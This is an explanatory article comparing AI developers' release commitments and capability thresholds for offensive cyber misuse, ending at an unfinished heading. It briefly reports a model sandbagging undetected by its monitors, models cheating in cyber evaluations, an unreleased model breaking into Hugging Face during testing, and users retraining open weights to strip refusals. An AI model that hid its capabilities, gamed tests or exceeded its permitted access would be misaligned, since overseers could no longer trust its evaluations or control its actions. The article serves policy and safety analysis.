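# AI developers' release commitments for models with offensive cyber capability, and whether they reduce misuse

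## Offensive cyber capability and the ways a model can be released

A release commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about what it will do before it releases a new model. Since 2023 most of the large developers have published such promises, and many cover offensive cyber capability, which is a model's ability to find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks, or carry out an intrusion. Usually the developer promises to test the model and, if the tests show that misuse could cause serious damage, to add safeguards, give fewer people access, or withhold the model. People disagree about whether this prevents any attacks, mainly because an attacker who cannot get one model may get another.

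### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages. The best-known version, from the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, has seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. In an invented example, a thief wants the customer records of Harrow Freight, a haulage company whose website lets customers track their parcels.

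The thief starts with reconnaissance, learning what software runs the tracking site and how old it is. Next the thief needs a flaw in that software. It may be an old flaw for which Harrow never installed the maker's fix, or a zero-day, which has no fix because the maker does not yet know about it. The thief then has to write an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids, and pair it with a program that will be useful once inside (weaponisation). The thief sends the package to the site (delivery), the flaw lets it run (exploitation), the program installs itself so that it survives a restart (installation), and it opens a connection back to the thief (command and control). The tracking server holds no customer records, so the thief has to move through Harrow's network from machine to machine until one of them gives access to the database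 and the copying can begin.

Some of these steps take far more effort than others. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger from AI is that it could drastically reduce the effort needed for stages that used to demand much time or rare skill. The Google DeepMind team used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose typical attack chains, then looked for the points where attackers tend to get stuck. They concluded that tests of AI models focus on exploitation and too rarely measure reconnaissance, hiding from defenders and staying inside a network, where models also showed promise. So a model that cannot find a zero-day may still help an attacker considerably against Harrow, particularly if Harrow is slow to install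 fixes.

### The same skill in other hands

Suppose Harrow hires a security tester. The tester studies the tracking site, looks for a flaw, and writes an exploit to prove that the flaw matters. The thief does the same work, but the tester has Harrow's permission and hands over a report. That permission seldom shows in what a user types into a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a request to look for vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse, so even a developer that monitors its users has difficulty telling legitimate requests from malicious ones.

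It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from a better model. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But defenders usually have better access to their own systems, and attackers can't use a flaw that defenders fix first. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the final, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The report also says that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers do not. A rule that makes a model refuse all security work would therefore also hinder Harrow's tester.

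### Helping a person and acting alone

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available. It comes in at least two forms, which Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift and throughput uplift. Capability uplift lets a novice write the exploit for Harrow's site, which they could never have written before. An expert who could always have written it gets throughput uplift if the model lets them attack two hundred haulage firms in the time one attack used to take. A test that measures only whether novices succeed will not detect the expert's gain in throughput.

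A model can also carry out an attack itself. The attacker names the target and the goal, and the model works through the stages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Computing power and money then limit the number of attacks more than the attacker's time does. Automation can also be partial. In November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, one developer reported an intrusion in which its model had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. A model might also start an attack that nobody asked for, and rules about who may use the model do little to prevent that.

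### Four ways to release a model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access to an AI system, from fully closed to fully open. Four release options are enough to follow the argument over cyber capability.

| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The developer's own staff and perhaps a few outside testers | Release it later in any form |
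| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Monitor use, tighten safeguards, cut off a user, withdraw the model |
| General release with misuse safeguards | Any paying or registered user | The same, but for a far larger crowd about whom it knows less |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Stop offering the download and publish a newer version, which users may ignore |

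Misuse safeguards are the refusals, account checks, monitoring and classifiers that stop users from getting harmful help. A classifier is a separate program that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks or flags harmful ones. Most of these safeguards depend on the model running on computers that the developer or its partners control, and a developer gives up that control when it releases the model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. It also describes how users can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing and then share the altered copy, so the retraining needs to succeed only once.

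The release options are less distinct in practice than they look in the table. Even with closed access, there are things the developer cannot take back. If it bans the Harrow thief in March, the exploit that the thief wrote in February still works. Vetted users can share their passwords or their screens. Weights can also leak. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service began. Even when weights are open, the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, and Tse and colleagues infer that the danger from them is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Companies that host open-weight models for others can monitor some of the use, though an attacker with suitable machines does not need a host.

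### Where release commitments came from

The first well-known attempt to control risk through the manner of release concerned text generation rather than hacking. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the danger of fake news, impersonation and automated spam. The company then released the larger versions in steps, so that people could study each one before the next appeared, and called this staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the version with 124 million parameters came out in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, in an early case of vetted access, four research institutions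 studied possible misuse, detection and bias using the larger versions, which they could access under legal agreements or through a secure interface.

Critics objected at once. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but faulted the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The method was also no secret. OpenAI conceded in its first announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. A student in Munich soon replicated the model but decided not to publish it, while a group of students from Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. By August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article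 in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter.

When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This tells us little, because one would expect the same result whether the nine-month delay had worked or the model had never been of much use to propagandists. OpenAI had also looked for misuse by monitoring public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues admitted that state-backed groups, which have the most skill and money, are difficult to observe that way.

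OpenAI decided how to release GPT-2 after training it, whereas the safety frameworks of 2023 were promises made in advance. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. Governments had begun to ask for something similar, and six companies published outlines of their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

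At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to adopt what had been the practice of a few firms. The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, now called Z.AI. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promises to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, assess risks before deploying a model, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it will stay below them. If no safeguard will keep the risk under the threshold, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

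The commitment is strongly worded, but it is voluntary, and the signatories choose their own thresholds. The text does not require every framework to cover cyberattacks or any other specific risk. It also applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so, read literally, a company could release a model somewhat behind the leaders without breaking the pledge, whatever that model could do to Harrow. By March 2025 four more companies had signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies. Nine of them covered cyberattacks, and eight set conditions for halting a deployment.

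### Marginal risk and substitution

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what attackers could already do with other tools. To estimate it, Kapoor and colleagues ask an analyst to identify the threat and who poses it, establish the existing risk and which defences already work, show what the new model changes, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. In 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open-weight model. That judgment was reasonable for the models of the time, but it should not be carried over to those of 2026.

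How much a new model adds to attackers' abilities depends heavily on what it is compared with. It may add a great deal to what a search engine offers and almost nothing to what a rival released last month. The Frontier Model Forum describes a dilemma in choosing the baseline. If a developer measures against a fixed point in the past, it may hold back while less careful competitors go ahead. If it measures against whatever is already on the market, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release, which the Forum calls "risk creep". In a hypothetical example, if each of five releases lets attackers do 10% more than the one before, every developer can call its own step small, but after the fifth release attackers can do about 61% more than they could before the first (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

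Substitution is the same problem from the attacker's side. An attacker who cannot use one model uses another to achieve the same result. If a model refuses to help Harrow's thief, but the thief has an equally good open-weight model, the refusal protects nobody. If the substitute is worse, more expensive, or available only six months later, the refusal has some benefit, though perhaps only delay. That delay is worth very little unless Harrow installs its fixes in the meantime.

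A commitment protected Harrow only if it led the developer to withhold something it would otherwise have released, or to release it with stronger safeguards. The thief must also have been ready to use the model, able to break in with its help, and unable to find an adequate replacement before Harrow closed the gap. Any break-in that Harrow's tester would have prevented with the same model counts against the commitment. A tally of attacks captures none of this. Bengio and colleagues caution that even a recorded rise may come from better detection as well as from AI, and a fall would be just as ambiguous. A commitment's effect is the difference between the number of attacks that took place and the number that would have taken place without it, and only the first can be observed.

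## What the commitments say and how they are worded

Whether a release commitment makes a developer hold anything back depends on its exact wording. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without strong misuse safeguards if its safety team concludes that the model lets a person with little training break into a well-defended network, which that person could not do with a search engine. The promise might include an exception for cases where a competitor has already released an equal model without any such safeguards.

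The capability here is breaking into a well-defended network, and the attacker is a person with little training. The search engine is the baseline for measuring uplift. The trigger is the safety team's conclusion, the duty is to add safeguards or hold the model back, and the competitor clause is an exception. Changing any of these six elements can reverse the outcome. For instance, if the baseline were the best open-weight model instead of the search engine, the company's model might no longer count as dangerous. Real commitments often leave an element unstated, so the company has to fill it in when a case arises.

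### The thresholds side by side

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Most are capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do. Meta uses outcome thresholds, which describe a harmful event and how much the model would contribute to it. The Forum considers capability thresholds easier to test than a numerical limit on risk, and a better guide to danger than the computing power used in training. Outcome thresholds are more directly linked to harm, but developers find it hard to define realistic scenarios for them.

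The table uses the Forum's wording, except that Anthropic's entry reflects its policy of July 2026.

| Developer and level | Capability or outcome | Attacker assumed | Baseline | Degree required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Discovering new, "high-value" vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | "Moderately skilled", e.g. with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift" |
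| Google DeepMind | High-impact cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated, though "additional expected harm" implies one | "Sufficient uplift" for harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break-in to a corporate network that follows best practice | Not stated | Not stated | Automated "end-to-end" |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Finding and exploiting critical zero-days in popular software | Not stated | How fast defenders can find and fix the flaws | Automated and "reliable" |
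| Meta, Cyber 3 | Economic damage through long-running fraud and scams | Not stated | Not stated | "Widespread" |
| Microsoft, High | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, e.g. through new zero-day exploits | Low to medium skill | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift" |
| Microsoft, Critical | Exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies against "hardened targets" | Low skill for the vulnerabilities; a well-resourced expert for the strategies | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift" for the novice; "enables" for the expert |
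| OpenAI, High | Scaling up attacks, including by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Not stated | None in the threshold itself | "Removes existing bottlenecks" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies carried out from a broad goal | No skilled attacker needed | None in the threshold itself | Working exploits "without human intervention", or whole attacks |
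| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – | – |

xAI signed the Seoul commitments but is not a member of the Forum, whose comparison therefore leaves it out.

According to the Forum, its members are converging on two scenarios, one in which a model lets non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and one in which a model carries out whole attacks by itself. The Forum also notes that the frameworks focus on beginners and mostly omit highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups could do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, since it covers an expert who gains new strategies. OpenAI's High level can also cover an expert, because its only test is whether the model removes a bottleneck, whoever the attacker is. An expert who gets throughput uplift, and so attacks many more firms in the same time, fits OpenAI's wording well but not Amazon's, which concerns what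 a moderately skilled person can newly do.

Small differences in wording also affect which models meet a threshold. Amazon's threshold requires a model to help find new flaws *and* automate the exploits, so a model that found flaws but left the user to write the exploits would fall short. OpenAI joins its examples with "or" and introduces them with "including", so it could count such a model as High if finding flaws had been the bottleneck for attackers.

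Amazon is the only company to write a comparison with other tools into its cyber threshold. OpenAI makes the comparison earlier, when it decides which kinds of risk to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in that form, at that scale or at that cost with existing tools. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example and excludes frontier AI from the comparison. Under that criterion, a rival's new model cannot remove a risk from OpenAI's list, whereas Amazon's baseline moves whenever somebody publishes a better tool.

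Meta's Cyber 2 threshold also depends on events outside the company. It covers zero-days that a model can exploit before defenders find and patch them. If defenders get faster, perhaps by using AI themselves, a model has to be more capable to reach the threshold. This makes sense if the aim is to measure harm, but an outsider can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold without knowing how quickly thousands of software makers find and patch zero-days.

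### From trigger to duty

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company gets from testing a model to deciding on its release. Before release, staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study. It considers all the evidence together, so a test score alone doesn't trigger the duty.

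If the group finds that a model has reached High, staff write a second report listing the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then recommends a decision, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

In 2026 OpenAI used a more cautious trigger than a firm finding that a model had Critical capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra. Under this trigger, an unclear test result counts in favour of caution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes the same approach. OpenAI says there that it has done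 this "out of an abundance of caution", but does not promise to do it every time.

If OpenAI rates a model High on cyber capability, it must protect the model against theft to its High security standard and contribute to policies and tools for defenders. It must also put misuse safeguards in place before releasing the model outside the company, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a misuse safeguard works: that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access can be trusted. The third is the basis for vetted access. A decision to release a model's weights counts as a new deployment if the existing reports no longer fit it, and OpenAI's testers are then supposed to retrain the model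 as an attacker might.

At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This duty sounds much stricter, but OpenAI writes the standard itself, and the text sets no minimum beyond the general requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development. A company that had drafted its standard in advance might hardly have to stop, which could reflect either good preparation or a weak standard.

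OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides cyber capability into three tiers. The first covers help equivalent to publicly available resources and practical help with attacks that use known methods. The second and third largely repeat High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce it.

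According to the Forum, reaching a threshold in its members' frameworks normally leads to additional safeguards. All six companies in the table also signed the Seoul pledge, which is only as strict on cyberattacks as the limit each company set for itself.

### Words that leave room for judgement

None of the companies in the table attaches a number to "material", "meaningful" or "sufficient" uplift. Suppose a developer asks 200 beginners to break into a practice network, and 10 of the 100 using a search engine succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 using the model. The model has doubled the success rate, but 80 of the 100 people using it still failed. One reviewer could call that significant uplift and another could deny it, and both readings would fit the text. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement, which makes companies hard to compare, and suggests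 that they agree on what "significant" means.

"Hardened" raises a similar problem. OpenAI's High level mentions "reasonably hardened targets", and its Critical level mentions hardened ones. Harrow is slow to install fixes and is probably neither, so a model that could break into every company like it, but into no bank, might not meet the part of the High threshold that covers automated operations. The model could still meet the other part, which covers automated discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, but OpenAI does not define that phrase either. Meta is more concrete. Its example of a well-protected company is one that has installed every fix and requires a second proof of identity at login. But the Forum finds little agreement in the industry on what counts as best security practice.

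OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Minimising a risk normally means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop earlier, at a point the framework does not specify. Soon after the text came out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework gives no level of assurance for safeguards, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". He was particularly worried about the cyber thresholds. The criticism is fair as far as the wording goes, because two honest reviewers could read the same safeguards report and disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

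The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The theft of Harrow's customer records falls far below both. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, and a classifier that stops an attack on a power grid may well stop an attack on a haulage company. But the commitment itself concerns catastrophes, so a developer could keep it while ordinary computer crime rose.

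Commitments with exact wording can become outdated, because a test that is hard this year may be easy next year and attackers change their methods. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new dangers or raise alarms too early. The revised policy instead required the company to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Flexible wording lets a company react to something it didn't foresee, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is using that freedom carefully.

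### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then promises that tied stricter safeguards to levels of capability. The October 2024 revision loosened many details but kept the central promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for state weapons programmes and dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at that level. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders the company had to protect its models against.

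Anthropic's version 2.2 also listed, under "Cyber Operations", the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, such as by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. The Forum printed this text next to the other companies' thresholds, but Anthropic had listed it as a capability to investigate, not one that required a fixed set of safeguards.

The Forum published its comparison on 13 February 2026. Eleven days later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, and by July it had issued four more revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has four thresholds, none of which covers cyberattacks. The first covers known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers new ones. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the fourth covers the automation of research, for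 now mainly AI research. The list of changes shows no cyber threshold added or removed since February, so the February rewrite seems to have removed the entry on cyber operations.

Anthropic gives no specific reason for leaving it out. It says the policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it uses "catastrophic" to mean the worst possible harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic may think cyberattacks are unlikely to reach that level, or that other policies deal with them better, but these are guesses. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's equivalent of that framework contains cyber tiers, so Anthropic's may also cover cyber.

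Anthropic (2026) did give reasons for the rewrite as a whole when it announced version 3.0. It reported that the old policy had worked in some ways, since it had pushed the company to build better classifiers and other developers had adopted similar frameworks. But the thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than expected. For example, models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which it was not yet possible to secure a model against the most capable state attackers.

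With the rewrite, Anthropic ended its unilateral pause pledge. Under the old policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has yet to match them.

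Here, "highly capable" describes a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that was exceptionally good at hacking but fell short of that threshold would not trigger either promise. Anthropic adds that it may pause in other situations too, and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. The policy therefore allows it to withhold a model because of its cyber capability, but releasing such a model with weak safeguards would not breach any cyber threshold in the policy.

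OpenAI has changed its framework less often. In April 2025 it dropped its Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no part in operations, and kept High and Critical. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and added a clause about competitors.

In the 2025 text OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before it had one. By August 2026 it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it had not updated the framework. This reversed the order OpenAI had led readers to expect, but it broke no explicit duty because OpenAI had not promised the update. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that later that month OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. One cause was Astra,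 and the other was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement for its April 2025 thresholds by early December 2026, although it has called them out of date. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing a major training run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the safeguards OpenAI uses in research, inside the company and after release.

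### When a competitor releases first

Both companies have a rule for when others release dangerous models. OpenAI calls the problem marginal risk. Another developer might release a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, which would raise the risk in the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

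Anthropic's rule is mostly about procedure. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that explains the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic may conclude that the risk from the whole industry is high and still go ahead, partly because its own models add relatively little. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report. If the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors, must approve it too.

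The two rules protect against different failures. OpenAI limits how far its safeguards can fall, but its clause does not require anyone else's approval. Anthropic requires approval from people with less stake in a quick release, but sets no minimum for the safeguards. The extra approval also applies to the Risk Report, which Anthropic does not publish with every new model. Since cyber is not among the four thresholds, the rule affects a cyber risk only if Anthropic chooses to include that risk in its analysis.

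Supporters of such clauses can argue that if the thief already has an equally good open-weight model, safeguards on a closed one only hinder Harrow's tester. Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. In late 2026 OpenAI similarly called for shared rules because a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. It is also more honest for a company that expects to give way under competitive pressure to publish its conditions beforehand than to make an absolute promise and abandon it later.

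The substitution argument depends on every blocked attacker switching to an open-weight model and doing just as well with it, but some would lack the hardware or skill to run one. If safeguards on a closed model block 100 would-be attackers and 70 of them carry out the same attack with an open-weight model, the safeguards still prevent 30 attacks. To relax the safeguards safely, the developer needs evidence about how many people switch, which a comparison of test scores doesn't provide.

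A further objection is that these clauses let the least careful developer influence everyone else. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its competitor is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It works reasonably well if the competitor is another closed service with moderate safeguards. If the competitor has released open weights, users can strip the safeguards, so almost any protection is "more protective" and the requirement limits very little. Nearly all of the constraint then comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself assesses. If competitors make such comparisons in turn, they can also produce the risk creep that the Forum warned of.

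On balance, the case for an exception is good if attackers can easily switch to a similar model and the developer has to show its reasoning, but weak if the developer only has to show that such a model exists. OpenAI's public acknowledgement and Anthropic's additional approvals are therefore useful, although neither lets an outsider reject the comparison.

### One model under three policies

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and wants to sell access to it. The thief who is after Harrow's records has taken a few university courses in security. The new model could help the thief find unknown flaws in widely used parcel-tracking software, and would then write and run the exploits automatically. But some months ago, another company released an open-weight model that does all of this equally well.

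If the developer is Amazon, the capability and the attacker both match its threshold. But Amazon counts only uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, and a model that anyone can download is a public tool on any ordinary reading. The new model adds nothing material to what the open-weight model already provides, so it stays below the threshold and triggers no duty. Amazon doesn't need to invoke an exception and has nothing to announce under the threshold. The same model would have crossed the threshold if Amazon had tested it before the open-weight release. A baseline of this kind can therefore have the effect of a competitor clause without the conditions that OpenAI attaches to its own.

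OpenAI would probably classify the model as High, because it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter to real attackers. It is possible but strained to argue that the open-weight model had already removed the "existing bottlenecks", leaving none for the new model to remove. That reading would make the separate clause about competitors nearly redundant, and it fits badly with a framework that excludes frontier AI from its "net new" comparison.

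OpenAI would then have to meet all the High requirements, including putting misuse safeguards in place before release. The open-weight model would affect the decision only after that. The Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' deployments when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI could go further and use its competitor clause. That clause would require OpenAI to confirm what the open-weight model can do, conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk, and make the change public.

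The tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* are less clear about this case. The new model gives help equivalent to a public resource, which suggests the first tier, but it also automates finding and exploiting flaws, which suggests the second. OpenAI would presumably choose the higher tier, given its stated caution, but the framework does not specify which description takes priority.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the model would cross no threshold, whether or not the open-weight model existed. Anthropic would have to cover it in its next Risk Report, as it must for every publicly released model, and explain how it chose which dangers to analyse. If Anthropic included cyberattacks, judged the industry-wide risk to be high and relied heavily on the open-weight model to justify going ahead, it would need approval from the Board and the trust. If it left cyberattacks out, the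 policy would require no further analysis of them, whereas version 2.2 would have put the capability on a list for investigation.

Without the open-weight model, Amazon's result would change most, because the new model would then cross its threshold. OpenAI's duties would stay the same, but it could no longer use the open-weight model to justify weaker safeguards. Anthropic would still have no cyber threshold to apply.

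## How a developer judges that a model has reached a threshold

A developer sets the model tasks and judges from the results whether it meets a threshold such as "removes existing bottlenecks" or "meaningful uplift", because no single measurement can show this. Usually the developer switches safeguards off for the tests, gives the model the tools a hacker would use, and asks security experts to judge what the scores don't measure. A named body, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining evidence like this, but acknowledges that it is still unclear which combination is enough.

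### Finding out the most a model can do

Developers often test a model at three points, according to the Frontier Model Forum: before they add safeguards, after they add them, and close to release, because late training can change the model. The first test is meant to show the most the model can do, since a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero even if it could write one. Testers also give the model a command line, hacking tools and a scaffold, which is software that lets it work through many steps. Every developer sets up its tests differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

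Test results also depend on how many tokens (short pieces of text) testers let a model use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of short hacking tasks, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). In larger exercises it allows up to 100 million, and recent models' performance was still improving with more tokens at that limit. A failure therefore shows only that one version of a model failed with certain tools and a certain token limit.

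Models can also deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected by its monitors, though mainly when researchers had told it to evade them. High scores can mislead too if a model cheats, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### What the tests measure and miss

In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a security weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon gave its model Nova Premier forty public CTF tasks and counted those it solved in a single response. This rule is strict because a real attacker can try again after an error. Amazon also used question-and-answer tests and studies with human experts.

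CTFs are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but the format reveals that there is something to find, and solutions to public tasks may have been in the model's training data. CTFs also become too easy as models improve. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI has retired its own CTF set because its models scored too close to the maximum.

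Exploit-writing benchmarks use real flaws. ExploitGym, for example, has 869 challenges, 186 of them in the core of the Linux operating system. According to OpenAI, the model receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an exploit that runs code on another machine. A separate AI judge checks that the exploit uses the intended flaw. This measures whether the model can exploit a known flaw, as a thief would need to do if Harrow had not installed a fix. It doesn't measure whether the model can find the flaw, get to the right machine or stay hidden.

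Other tests have no planted flaw. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, gives models real software and devices and a goal to reach. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that adding one browser extension or changing one setting can open or close a route into the system, so a success applies to the particular configuration tested. Simulated networks, also called cyber ranges, test whether a model can link many steps across several machines, but they often have no defenders.

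A controlled trial measures uplift directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine or similar tools. The methods above don't, because no novice takes part. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) extends the trial design in biology by comparing novices who have AI models, novices who don't, human experts, and the models working alone, so it can also reveal cases where a model makes novices perform worse.

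Meta ran a simpler study of hacking for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its 62 volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attacked one practice target using only the internet, then a similar one using both the internet and Llama 3. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model. All used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. Llama 3 is also far weaker than the models of 2026.

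OpenAI assessed Astra using benchmarks and expert-led tests rather than a controlled trial. That is defensible for a threshold about what a model can do without human help. The lack of a trial would matter more under Amazon's or Microsoft's thresholds, which concern how much a model helps someone of limited skill.

### The evidence that Astra is Critical

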